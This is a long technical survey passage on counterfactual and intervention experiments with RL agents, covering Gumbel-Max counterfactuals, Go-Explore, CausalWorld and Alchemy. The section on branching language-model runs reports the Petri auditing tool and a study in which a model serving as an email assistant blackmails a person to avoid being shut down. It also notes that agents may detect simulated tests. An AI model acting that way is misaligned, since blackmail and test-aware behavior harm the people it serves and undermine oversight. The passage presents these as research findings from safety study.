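Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules out such answers. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if the change of action multiplied the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, this leaves outcomes 2 and 4. They then give a mechanism that meets the condition, the Gumbel-Max model. Each outcome j gets a score, log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the outcome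 with the highest score occurs. To find the counterfactual, one keeps only g values that would have produced the observed outcome, then recomputes the scores with the new action's probabilities. For the table above, this gives outcome 2 with probability 10/13, about 77 percent, and outcome 4 otherwise.

The same probabilities have now given three answers. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test their assumption, and they don't know whether other mechanisms could also satisfy the condition.

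An experimenter with a simulator can always get an answer about what would have happened in a given run if the agent had acted differently, because the program contains one particular mechanism for determining outcomes. But that answer may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order in which a programmer listed the outcomes. Buesing and colleagues prove that counterfactual results, averaged over all the observed runs, give the correct average effect of a change if the model is right. A claim about a single run, such as "the agent would have survived this episode if it had turned left", needs more support when chance plays a part after the turn.

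### When nobody saved the luck

Outside a simulator, the random events have to be inferred from a record, and both papers show how this can go wrong.

In the Sokoban study, the relevant source of chance was the puzzle's starting layout. Buesing and colleagues wanted to predict a trained agent's performance without running it in the real environment. They had records of 50-step episodes in which another player moved at random. One approach was to train a generative model to produce new layouts and run the agent on those, but the layouts were often unsolvable and the predictions were far off. The other approach was to infer the layout behind each recorded episode and run the agent on that. The error shrank as the model was given more of the episode, and the predictions were accurate when it was given all 50 steps. Agents trained on inferred layouts also did better than agents trained on generated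 ones.

This success relied on Buesing and colleagues giving their model the true rules of the game and training the part that infers layouts on examples that included the hidden state. They warn that poor inference can lead the model to attribute bad luck to the agent's action, which makes the alternatives look better than they are.

Oberst and Sontag built a medical example designed to produce wrong conclusions. Their simulated patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a doctor can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation. The score is 1 if a patient leaves hospital and −1 if the patient dies. They recorded 1,000 patients treated under a nearly optimal policy that deviated at random 5 percent of the time. They then removed each patient's glucose level and diabetes status from the records, learned a model of the disease from the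 remaining data, and derived a new treatment policy from that model.

Standard methods for judging a policy from old records rated the new policy above the doctor's, but tests on new simulated patients showed that it was much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic because it used the same faulty model, but the individual counterfactuals, though wrong, were useful for choosing which cases to review. In about 10 percent of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have gone home under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one such case and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model's data did not include glucose, so it had learned that patients whose other signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

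### Returning to a saved state in order to explore

Some researchers use saved states to find rewards that an agent would otherwise never reach. Rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge are notoriously hard to reach because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued in *Go-Explore* that agents fail at the game partly because they forget how to get back to promising places and partly because they make random moves on the way.

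The algorithm keeps an archive of places it has visited. It shrinks each screen to a greyscale picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and treats all screens that shrink to the same picture as one place, or cell. It then picks a cell, restores the emulator state saved there, makes random moves, and adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry. This phase uses no neural network. In a second phase, the researchers train a network to reproduce the best routes in a version of the game with random disturbances.

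The trained agents averaged over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers also gave the algorithm some knowledge of the game, such as the room number and how many keys the player held, the average exceeded 650,000.

The results depend on restoring saved states, which a robot in a real building can't do. In a 2021 follow-up, *First return, then explore*, the team also trained a policy to travel back to chosen cells, which removes the need for saved states. But the original version is still useful for diagnosis. PPO agents scored zero in the simplified Kangaroo and Donkey Kong of the HackAtari study because they never found the first reward. A search from saved states could show whether random play can reach that reward from some point on the route, or whether getting it takes skill throughout.

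### What a single decision is worth

Saved states also let the experimenter measure directly how good an action is. The experimenter restores a state, tries each action in turn, lets the agent continue as usual, and averages the rewards. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) built this into a training method in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. In their "vine" variant, they run the policy, choose a set of states along the way, and start several short runs from each with different actions. They use the same random numbers for all the runs from one state, for the reason shown in the storm example.

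More accurate estimates did not always produce better agents. Across seven Atari games, the vine variant scored higher than the ordinary variant in two, lower in four, and the same in Pong. Vine also uses many more simulator steps per estimate and needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state, while the ordinary variant can run on a physical robot.

This drawback matters less when studying an agent that has finished training. In the Breakout tests, for example, a researcher could have used Toybox to export the state as the ball came down, then resumed from it repeatedly to measure the value of each paddle movement. The researcher could then tell a bad decision from a good one that ended badly.

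### Branching a language model's run

An agent built on a large language model writes text, some of which triggers tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model's weights don't change during a run, and it normally remembers only the conversation so far, so a stored conversation is a complete copy of the agent's memory. If the agent works on a computer, the experimenter also needs a snapshot of the machine's files and running programs from the same moment. Otherwise, the restored agent would find files that it has no memory of writing. Text games are easier to restore because Jericho, an interface to them, has functions for saving and loading a game's state.

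Exact repetition is harder to get. Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, and turning this randomness off doesn't guarantee identical answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. They traced the differences to rounding errors that varied with the number of requests the server processed together. After they rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were the same.

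Most researchers don't control the server, so they usually run many branches and compare how often something happens. This takes many runs. If an agent misbehaves in 30 percent of the branches with one message and 50 percent with another, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors with 20 branches per message, and about 2.9 with 100.

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, branches by rolling a conversation back. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the tools that the tested model calls. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can remove the latest messages and try something else. Another model then scores the transcripts. Restoring an earlier state is easy because the tools are simulated and the tested model's world is only text. But the auditor retains information from abandoned branches and searches for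 messages that bring out bad behavior. A Petri audit can therefore show that a model is capable of a behavior, but the share of branches in which it happens is a poor estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used branching in *Thought Branches* to test whether a model's written reasoning about its own survival leads it to blackmail. In their scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that it will be shut down, and sometimes blackmails the person responsible. The researchers returned to the point just before a sentence about self-preservation, let the model continue from there many times, and compared what it did when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead. The sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether the model blackmailed. Sentences written by a human and inserted into the reasoning had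 smaller and less stable effects than the model's own alternatives.

This last result fits the distinction between on-policy and off-policy states. A sentence the model would never write puts it in an unfamiliar state, and its reaction there may be weak evidence of how it reasons on its own. The finding about self-preservation is good evidence against taking the written reasoning at face value, but it doesn't show that the model lacks that motive, which might influence the whole text without depending on any single sentence.

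### Why live services cannot be rolled back

None of this works if the agent acts on systems that the experimenter doesn't control. If an agent sends an email and the experimenter then restores the conversation and the machine to the moment before, the email is still in the recipient's inbox. If the agent sends another one in the new branch, the recipient has two, and a reply to the first may arrive in the middle of the second branch. Restoring the saved state doesn't undo payments, bookings or posts on a website either. Other people also keep using the service, prices change, and the server may limit or block an account that repeats a request fifty times.

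*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries several actions on a web page, rates the results, and goes back to the most promising one. It goes back by resetting the test website and repeating the actions that led there. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, the search raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from about 19 to 26 percent. The paper notes that some actions, such as placing an order, can't be reversed on a real site, so this search could do damage there.

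To branch runs that use a live service, experimenters have to replace the service with a copy they can reset, or with another model that invents the replies. A copy of an online shop needs a working basket, stock levels and order history, and someone has to build and maintain them. Invented replies take less work, but they can contradict each other, and a capable agent may notice and behave as it does in a test. More cautiously, experimenters can let the agent run on the live service up to the first irreversible action, block that action, and branch only the decision about whether to take it. If the action is sending an email, they learn how often the agent would have sent it, but not what it would have done with the reply.

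## CausalWorld: a robot simulator with settable physical properties

Most of the variables that experimenters edit in Atari games, such as an enemy's position or a missing brick, appear on the screen. A robot also has to cope with properties it can discover only by touching things, such as the mass of a block. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator in which an experimenter can set such properties one at a time, to test how well a learned skill carries over to slightly different versions of a task.

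### The robot, the blocks and the score

CausalWorld simulates the TriFinger, an open-source robot with three fingers that work together over a small arena. Each finger has three joints. The physics engine PyBullet updates the scene 250 times per simulated second. The agent chooses angles or torques for the nine joints, or target positions for the fingertips. It receives either camera images or a list of numbers, the "structured observation", which includes the exact positions and speeds of the fingers and blocks. For a task with one block, the list has 56 entries.

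In every task, the robot has to arrange blocks to fill a goal shape. Eight programs called task generators produce these tasks. Four train basic skills: pushing a block across the floor, picking one up, picking one up and placing it elsewhere, and stacking two. The others, named Towers, Stacked Blocks, Creative Stacked Blocks and General, require larger structures. According to CausalWorld's *Task distributions*, each generator starts from one fixed goal shape and fixed block positions, which the experimenter then changes.

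One score covers all the tasks. CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.base_task* computes it as

score = volume of the goal shape that the blocks fill / total volume of the goal shape,

and counts a task as solved when the score exceeds 0.9. A cube pushed halfway into its goal scores 0.5. In the stacking task with two equal blocks, a robot also scores 0.5 if it puts one block in the lower half of the goal and leaves the other on the floor, so it can get halfway without stacking anything.

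The score alone gives an untrained agent little to learn from. In CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.picking*, a cube 6.5 cm wide starts on the floor and its goal is 15 cm up, so the score stays at zero until the cube has risen by about 5 cm. Ahmed and colleagues therefore add rewards for smaller steps. Wang (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, gives the pushing reward as 100 times the overlap, plus 250 times the reduction in the block's distance from the goal, plus 750 times the reduction in the fingertips' distance from the block.

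### Two ranges for every variable

An experimenter can set the mass, size, colour and position of each block, the size and position of the goal, the friction of the floor, gravity, and the masses of the robot's own parts. Most variables have two ranges, called space A and space B. The source code lists these values, among others:

| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass (kg) | 0.015–0.045 | 0.045–0.1 |
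| Length of a block's edge (m) | 0.055–0.075 | 0.075–0.095 |
| Distance of a block or goal from the centre (m) | 0–0.11 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Block colour (each of red, green and blue) | 0.5–1 | 0–0.5 |

CausalWorld's *Evaluation Protocols* describes spaces A and B as non-overlapping, but in the code the ranges of some variables overlap. Blocks can face any direction in both spaces, and the range of heights in B includes all the heights in A.

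An evaluation protocol states which variables change between test episodes and which space their values come from. Everything else stays at its default. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) lists the 12 standard protocols. One changes nothing, and four change a single variable within A: block mass, block size, the block's starting pose (its position and orientation) or the goal's pose. Another draws block mass from B. The other six change several variables at once, up to all of them.

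### Block mass as an example

In an invented example, an agent scores 0.90 in the default pushing task, 0.88 when block mass varies within A, and 0.60 when it varies within B. The three sets of episodes have the same starting positions, goal, block size and floor, so the heavier blocks in B must have caused the drop to 0.60. The experimenter could not identify this cause from a single score for a mixture of changes.

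The result is weaker evidence about why an agent fails with heavy blocks. To keep a block sliding slowly, the fingers must push with a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.5, the average block in A needs about 0.15 newtons and the average block in B about 0.36. Multiplying the floor's friction by 2.4 would raise the force by the same factor, so an agent that fails with heavy blocks may have trouble with sliding resistance in general. The experimenter could check by raising friction while keeping the mass at its default. None of the standard protocols does this, but two of them vary mass and both poses, and differ only in whether floor friction also varies.

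Mass is the only variable that the standard protocols change by itself in both spaces. When they take poses from B, they change the block's start and the goal together, so either change could cause an agent to fail. Experimenters can run the missing tests with CausalWorld's protocol generator, which accepts any choice of variables and space.

Whether the masses in space A are familiar to an agent also depends on its training. If block mass stayed at its default throughout training, almost every mass in A is also new to the agent, though closer to the default than those in B. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar masses requires an agent trained on the whole of A.

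### What 180 agents learned

Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents, five with different random seeds for each combination of the four basic skills, three algorithms and three curricula. PPO trained for up to 100 million steps, while SAC and TD3, which reuse stored experience, trained for 10 million. A curriculum here is a rule for what changes between training episodes. In one, nothing changed; in another, the goal moved within A; and in the third, every variable changed within A at once. The researchers then tested each agent for 200 episodes under each protocol.

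The documentation compares two training curricula for the pushing task. One agent trained with the same goal in every episode, and the other with a new goal from A each time. The first agent overfitted to its goal, while the second could also push the block to other goals. As in the corridor, "push the block to the goal" and "push the block to this spot" earn the same reward when the goal never moves.

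None of the algorithms learned to stack two blocks. Agents also failed to learn when every variable changed between episodes, even after 100 million steps with PPO. Only these agents trained on the whole of space A. The agents that learned to push had always trained with the default mass, so both mass protocols tested them on masses they had never handled. The experiment therefore had no competent agent that was familiar with space A but not with space B.

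### Why did full randomization fail?

One possible reason is that the agents rarely came across useful experience. When the block, the goal and the fingers all start in different places each episode, an untrained agent seldom gets the block into the goal by chance. Another is that the agents couldn't observe some of the randomized properties. The structured observation includes a block's size and position but not its mass or the friction of the floor, so an agent can need a gentle push in one episode and a hard one in the next for the same observation.

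Wang trained SAC agents to push a block while varying either its size, its weight or the position of the goal. The weight went up to 0.5 kg, five times the maximum in space B. Each learning curve averages ten seeds. When the size or goal varied, agents pretrained on a fixed version of the task learned faster than agents that started from scratch. With random goals, an agent pretrained only on grasping the block did about as well as one pretrained on pushing, with a tenth as much pretraining. This supports the idea that untrained agents lack useful experience.

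When the weights varied and the agents could not observe them, transferring the whole pre-trained network made learning much worse than starting from scratch. Wang suspects that the network's forecasts of reward, learned with one weight, were wrong for the others. The agents did best when they started with a fixed weight and switched to the full range before they had mastered it. Hidden weights therefore made training harder but did not prevent it. Wang also reports that adding such properties to the observation could make performance worse, which is evidence against hidden information being the main cause of the difficulty.

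Neither explanation is settled, because Wang varied one property at a time, while the failure occurred when all of them varied. CausalWorld is well suited to finding the cause, since an experimenter could randomize one more variable at a time until learning fails, then repeat the series with mass and friction included in the observation. If learning fails at the same point in both series, hidden information is probably not the cause.

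### Agents that infer hidden properties

Causal Curiosity, a 2021 method by Sontakke and colleagues, has the robot run small experiments to find out what kind of block it has. A planner learns action sequences that make blocks with different properties behave differently. The program then groups the outcomes and gives the agent the group label as an extra input.

He and colleagues extended this idea in a method called CausalCF. They trained a network to predict how blocks and fingers would move after an edit to the goal, and gave the agent the network's internal summary as an extra input. On the pushing task, a plain SAC agent trained with a fixed goal scored above 0.9 after about 1.5 million steps. When the goal moved in every episode, the plain agent reached only about 0.8 after 7 million steps, while CausalCF matched the fixed-goal result.

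He and colleagues then ran the 12 protocols. All their agents did better in A than in B, and worse whenever the block's starting position changed, which it never did in training. The full version of CausalCF did at least as well as the others on 10 of the 12. When they reused its summary for a new agent in the picking task, that agent did at least as well as one without it on 8 of the 12. They take this as confirmation that the summary captures causal mechanisms common to both tasks, but the evidence is weak. If the two agents were equally good and each protocol were a coin toss, the agent with the summary would win 8 or more about 19 percent of the time, and here ties are counted as wins for it.

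### Are the edits clean?

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines the requirement that an intervention change only its target. The mass edit comes close to meeting this requirement. It also changes the block's density, but the block stays the same size and a perfect score is still possible.

Changing a block's size without changing the goal's is a fat-hand edit, because it also changes the score the agent can reach. If the goal remains a 6.5 cm cube, a 5.5 cm cube fills at most (5.5/6.5)³ of it, or 61 percent. No cube with an edge below about 6.3 cm can exceed the threshold of 0.9. When the program draws length, width and height independently from space A, about 54 percent of the blocks are too small for the robot to solve the task, however well it places them. Larger blocks make the task easier. A 9.5 cm cube covers the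 whole goal even when it is 1.5 cm off centre, so an imprecise push can earn a perfect score.

The base code has a function in which a task generator can resolve contradictory edits, for example by resizing the goal along with the block, but the base version does nothing. Linking the two sizes removes the cap, but the task still gets easier as the block grows. A 6 mm error reduces the overlap by 11 percent for a 5.5 cm cube, which then fails, and by 6 percent for a 9.5 cm cube, which passes. Before interpreting a result about block size, an experimenter should apply the edit and read back both sizes, which CausalWorld makes easy.

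Some orientation errors also don't lower the score. The code represents each block and goal by two opposite corners of a box, which can't record a rotation. A cube in exactly the right place but turned 45 degrees from an unturned goal still gets a full score. Changing the goal's orientation may therefore affect the score less than it should.

Some combinations of settings are physically impossible. If an experimenter enlarges a 6.5 cm cube on the floor to 9.5 cm without moving its centre, its lower face will be 1.5 cm below the floor. CausalWorld simulates one step after an edit, checks the blocks and the robot, and undoes the edit if it finds a problem. It also returns a signal that the edit failed, and an experimenter who ignores this signal will record an unedited episode as an edited one. CausalWorld skips the check when an edit adds or removes objects, because its developers found the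 earlier scene hard to restore exactly. The check also doesn't test whether a physically possible task is solvable, and He et al. mention that some edits produced tasks that no agent could solve.

The base code also has a bug that makes the command for a single random edit draw its value from space A even when the experimenter has selected space B. An experimenter who relied on this command would think an agent had passed a test on unfamiliar values when the test had used only the usual ones.

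Exact repetition has limits too. According to a warning in CausalWorld's code, saving and restoring a state does not work if an edit happens in between, so an experimenter can't save a state, double a block's mass and then restore the saved state. It is safer to restart the episode and apply the edit at the beginning. Control by fingertip position is also non-deterministic, according to the code, because of the way PyBullet calculates joint angles. He et al. reported the same problem and controlled the joints directly instead.

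### From the simulator to the real robot

Ahmed and colleagues chose the TriFinger because researchers can build a real one at low cost and use it to run policies trained in simulation. They concede that this aim partly conflicts with free intervention. In a simulator, an experimenter can change gravity or the mass of a robot's finger between episodes. In a laboratory, the experimenter can paint a block, swap it for a heavier one or change the floor, but cannot change gravity.

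In *CausalWorld Overview*, Ahmed and colleagues describe transfer from simulation to the real robot as a possibility. The later CausalWorld studies described here stayed in simulation, though He and colleagues list a test on the real robot as future work. Wang reports that Allshire and colleagues based their rewards on CausalWorld's, and cites their study as an example of transfer from simulation to the real world. Their success supports the design of the rewards more than the accuracy of CausalWorld's physics.

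The same research group ran the Real Robot Challenge, a competition on real TriFingers, with separate simulation software. In a task for the 2021 challenge, the robot has to arrange dice in a pattern, and the program scores the arrangement from camera images. The group's GitHub account, rr-learning, also lists datasets recorded on the real robot.

Perception is one obstacle to transfer, because agents that use the structured observation (a list of numbers) receive exact positions, which a real robot has to estimate from its cameras. Wang tried to train agents on CausalWorld's images with several kinds of network, and none learned to push a block. Wang attributes this to the small size of the fingers in the images, which makes their positions hard to tell apart. Changing colours has no effect on agents that use the structured observation, since it contains no colours.

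Testing whether the edits are realistic is easier than testing whether a whole policy transfers. An experimenter could make five blocks of the same size with masses from 0.02 to 0.1 kg and run one trained policy on all of them, both in CausalWorld and on a real TriFinger. If the policy's score dropped by a similar amount from light to heavy blocks in both, that would show that the simulator's protocol measures a real effect, even if the policy scored lower on the real robot throughout. This test would cover only edits to mass, and a different physics engine might give different drops.

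### Other robot suites with controlled variation

CausalWorld's code was last updated in November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms. For vision-language-action models, researchers use suites such as LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, which mostly change what the robot sees and where objects are. CausalWorld can also change how heavy or slippery objects are. CARL adds settable "context features" to standard control tasks, but it isn't designed for robot hands and blocks. An experimenter who wants to vary mass or friction in a modern manipulation task can also edit the MuJoCo model directly, but must then choose the ranges, check that each combination is possible and make sure that the score still means the same thing.

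## Alchemy: a game whose hidden rules the experimenter knows

An agent that fails with heavy blocks in CausalWorld may not have noticed that they are heavy, or it may have noticed and still pushed them badly. To tell which, an experimenter would need to know what a perfect learner could have inferred from the same touches, which is very hard to calculate for a robot hand. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a game from DeepMind that makes this calculation possible. The hidden rules change between episodes, but a program draws them from a known set by a known procedure, so researchers can work out exactly what each move reveals.

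Alchemy tests meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it learns each new one faster. During training, the algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over millions of episodes, each with different rules. In a test episode the weights stay fixed, and the agent can adapt only through its memory of what has happened so far. The Atari agents in the earlier experiments did not need to adapt this way because the rules of their games never changed during training.

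The player sees a table with a cauldron, three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value. A marker on the stone shows this value, which the player earns by dropping the stone into the cauldron. An episode has ten trials of 60 seconds each. The "chemistry" determines which stones are valuable and what each potion does to them. The program draws a new chemistry for each episode and keeps it for all ten trials, but supplies new stones and potions for each trial. A player who works out the chemistry early can use it for the rest of the episode.

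### How the program draws a chemistry

Every stone occupies a corner of an invisible cube, with three coordinates that are each −1 or 1. Its value is the sum of the coordinates, except that the corner (1, 1, 1) is worth 15 instead of 3, so one corner is worth −3, three are worth −1, three are worth 1 and one is worth 15. Each potion sets one coordinate to either −1 or 1, which moves the stone along an edge of the cube, and does nothing if the coordinate already has that value.

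Some rules are the same in every episode. The values follow the formula above, and the potion colours come in pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. The program makes five choices for each chemistry.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which pair of potion colours changes which coordinate | 6 |
| Which potion in each pair raises the coordinate | 8 |
| How the cube is turned relative to size, colour and shape | 4 |
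| Which end of each axis is the valuable one | 8 |
| Which edges of the cube exist | 109 |

Multiplying these gives 167,424 chemistries. In one of the four orientations, each potion changes a single visible feature. In the others, the cube is turned by 45 degrees, so some potions change two features at once. Conditions such as "size can change only while the stone is purple" remove edges from the cube. The program picks zero to three such conditions with equal probability and never cuts a corner off completely.

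Finally, the program randomly chooses the stones and potions for each trial, their places on the table and the lighting. Even without counting the places and the lighting, a trial can start in about 124 billion ways.

### Three potions in one episode

Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, print parts of an episode that Gemini 2.5, a language model from Google, played in a text version of Alchemy. Each feature has only two values there, and the cube isn't turned. The first trial began with these stones:

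- purple, small and pointy, worth −1
- blue, small and pointy, worth +1
- purple, large and pointy, worth +1

There were three pink, three turquoise, three red and two yellow potions, one orange potion, and no green ones.

A player who knows the fixed rules can identify the best stone before using any potion. The first two stones differ only in colour, and the blue one is worth 2 more, so blue adds 1 and purple subtracts 1. By the same reasoning, large adds 1 and small subtracts 1. The first stone is purple, small and pointy, and it is worth −1. Purple and small together contribute −2, so pointy must add 1. The best stone, worth 15, is therefore blue, large and pointy.

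The effects of the potions are still unknown. There are six ways to match the three pairs of potions to the three features, and each pair can work in either direction, which gives 6 × 2³ = 48 possibilities. Three of Gemini's results narrow them down:

1. Pink did nothing to the small purple stone. If no edges are missing, pink must make stones purple, small or pointy, which leaves 24 possibilities. If edges may be missing, the other 24 become less likely but remain possible.
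2. Turquoise made the same stone large and raised its value to +1. Turquoise therefore enlarges stones, and pink, its opposite, shrinks them. Eight possibilities remain.
3. Turquoise did nothing to the small blue stone, which differed from the previous one only in colour. Size can therefore change only while a stone is purple, which removes two edges of the cube at once.

The table now has two large, pointy, purple stones, which would each be worth 15 if they turned blue. Red, yellow and orange are equally likely to turn a stone blue, but yellow is the best one to try first. If it makes the stone round instead, the orange potion can reverse the change, whereas there is no green potion to reverse red. If no further edges are missing, a player who tries yellow first, and then orange if nothing happens, can earn 20.5 points on average over the eight possibilities, as much as a player who knew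 the chemistry would. A player who starts with red earns a quarter of a point less on average.

In this episode, the red potion made stones purple and the yellow potion made them pointy. Only green could have produced a stone worth 15, so even a perfectly informed player would have finished the trial with 3 points. Gemini's notes after the trial listed the small, round, purple stone among the best, although it is the worst under the rules. By the fifth trial, Gemini had identified the best stone, but it still wrote that pink had no effect. The researchers had not told it that potions come in pairs, and it had not inferred this from its results with turquoise.

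### Ideal observer, oracle and random heuristic

Wang and colleagues built an "ideal observer" that starts with every possible chemistry and, after each observation, discards those that the result contradicts. It then searches all sequences of moves to the end of the trial and picks the move with the highest expected reward. Their "oracle" is given the chemistry from the start. Their "random heuristic" dips a randomly chosen stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 or the potions run out. It deposits only stones with a positive value.

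The table shows average scores over 1,000 test episodes. The last column rescales these scores so that the random heuristic is at 0 percent and the ideal observer is at 100 percent.

| Player | Score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| V-MPO, 3D game | 156.2 | 8% |
| V-MPO, symbolic game | 155.4 | 7% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 | −4% |

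V-MPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The agents trained on about 4.4 million episodes of the 3D game, and the V-MPO agent trained on a billion episodes of the symbolic one.

An agent could in principle outscore the ideal observer, which plans only to the end of the current trial and never gives up points to learn something for later ones. Planning over the whole episode would take too much computation, and Wang and colleagues found that one trial usually rules out most chemistries anyway. Not knowing the chemistry at the start lowers the ideal observer's score by only about 4 points out of 288. A good player can therefore learn the chemistry while losing very few points, so Alchemy is a better test of whether an agent uses what it has seen than of whether it explores cleverly.

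### Locating the failure

Wang and colleagues call the result a failure of meta-learning. The agents had learned to dip stones and deposit valuable ones. But after millions of chemistries, they had not learned the rules common to all of them, or how to use those rules to work out the current chemistry. They scored about as well as a player that ignores the chemistry. The researchers then looked for the cause, mainly in the V-MPO agent.

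The experimenters first removed the difficulties of seeing and moving. In the symbolic version, the agent receives a list of the features of all stones and potions, and each action names a stone and the potion or cauldron to put it in. The agent's score stayed the same.

The agent had also seen enough to work out the chemistry. After each trial, the researchers counted the chemistries still compatible with what the agent had observed, and found that its moves had ruled out most of them. With this kind of information, the ideal observer used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, but the V-MPO agent's potion use did not fall.

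To test whether the V-MPO agent knew about potion pairs, the Alchemy paper compared its moves with the predictions of two simple model players, one that used the pairing rule and one that didn't. The model without the rule predicted the agent's moves better, and it also better predicted those of the random heuristic.

When the researchers gave V-MPO the true chemistry as an additional input, it came very close to the ideal observer in the symbolic game, so it could choose good actions once it knew the chemistry. It also improved greatly when it received the ideal observer's list of chemistries that were still possible, and it then used fewer potions in later trials. In the 3D game, both inputs helped much less until the researchers added the symbolic description of the table, so the agent evidently had trouble relating the chemistry to what it saw.

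The list of remaining chemistries gives the agent both a memory of past results and the conclusions to draw from them, so the improvement doesn't show which of these the agent lacked. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the agent only a record of past results.

One change improved the agent's performance without giving it hidden information at test time. During training, the researchers also made the network predict how many stones on the table had each feature and how many potions there were of each colour. These answers were already in the agent's input, yet with this extra training V-MPO came close to the ideal observer in the symbolic game. Training the network to predict the chemistry itself helped less.

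### Later agents on the symbolic game

In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) trained a much smaller agent on a single graphics processor. Its memory recorded each stone before and after dipping, the potion's colour and the reward. In the original game, an agent chooses a potion by its position on the table, so the same action may use a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in the next. In their version, the input gives the number of potions of each colour, and the agent chooses a colour. They also penalized wasteful moves during training, such as using a potion that has no effect.

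*A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers, 2022) kept the original actions and used a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from the episode so far. The transformer learned from a million episodes of random play, a thousandth of V-MPO's training. To choose a move, the program uses these predictions to search a tree of possible futures, adding a set number of branches, called expansions.

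| Agent on the symbolic game | Score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pinon and colleagues, 100 expansions per move | 79.3 | −48% |
| The same, 1,250 expansions | 207.1 | 44% |
| The same, 10,000 expansions | 251.5 | 76% |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, new format | 272.9 | 92% |
| The same, without the penalties | 236.1 | 65% |
| The same, with penalties but the original input | 243.8 | 71% |
| The same, with penalties but the original input and actions | 156.3 | 7% |

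Pinon and colleagues got all three scores from the same trained network, so the large differences between them are due to the search. With too little search, an agent that predicts the game well still plays worse than the random heuristic.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested their agents with the memory switched off, an experiment missing from the V-MPO study. With the new format, the score dropped from 273 to 169. With the original actions, it stayed at about 156, so that agent had not been using its memory. A record of past results wasn't enough to make the agent draw conclusions from them when its actions referred to positions rather than colours. The new format also supplies counts of potions by colour, which may explain why the same counts helped V-MPO.

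Even the agent that scored 273 had not learned all the rules. AlKhamissi and colleagues counted the potions it wasted when it could have inferred from earlier results that they would have no effect. The ideal observer never made this mistake. The agent made fewer such mistakes than the random heuristic, but still made many that knowing the potion pairs would have prevented.

### Does the game favour methods that share its assumptions?

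Wang and colleagues concede that Alchemy is "specific in its construction". One can object that a designed set of rules rewards whichever method shares its designers' assumptions, and these results support the objection. Letting the agent choose a colour builds in the rule that potions of the same colour act alike, which agents were supposed to discover. This raised the score by 87 points in the experiments. Pinon and colleagues note that each variable in Alchemy depends on only some of the others, and that methods that learn a model of such an environment can in theory need far fewer samples. A high score in Alchemy is therefore weak evidence that an agent can discover hidden structure in general.

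The objection matters less when Alchemy is used as a diagnostic tool. When one built-in assumption raises an agent from 7 to 71 percent of the gap, researchers learn which regularity it had failed to find. The generating program is public, so they could also test how much an agent depends on an assumption by changing the program, for example by making red and green act independently in some episodes. An agent that assumed the pairing would keep wrongly inferring green's effects from red's, while a more flexible one would adjust after a few potions.

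### Language models and other hidden-rule games

Sawyer and colleagues tested whether language models could play Alchemy without any training on it. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4o for ten episodes in each condition and divided each score by what the oracle would have earned with the same stones and potions. This adjusts for trials like the one above, where no player could have earned more than 3 points.

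With only a basic description of the game, Gemini clearly beat the random heuristic, o4-mini beat it by less, and the other two did not significantly outperform it. Telling the models the fixed rules, such as the potion pairs, greatly raised the scores of all but Gemini, which was already doing well. Asking the models to write a summary after each trial also helped, and with summaries all except o4-mini improved significantly over the episode.

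Sawyer and colleagues treat improvement from the first trial to the last five as evidence of meta-learning. But a model can improve just by learning what the potions do in the current episode, without learning anything about chemistries in general. A model that has learned the general rules can also show little improvement because it does well from the first trial, which seems to have happened with Gemini.

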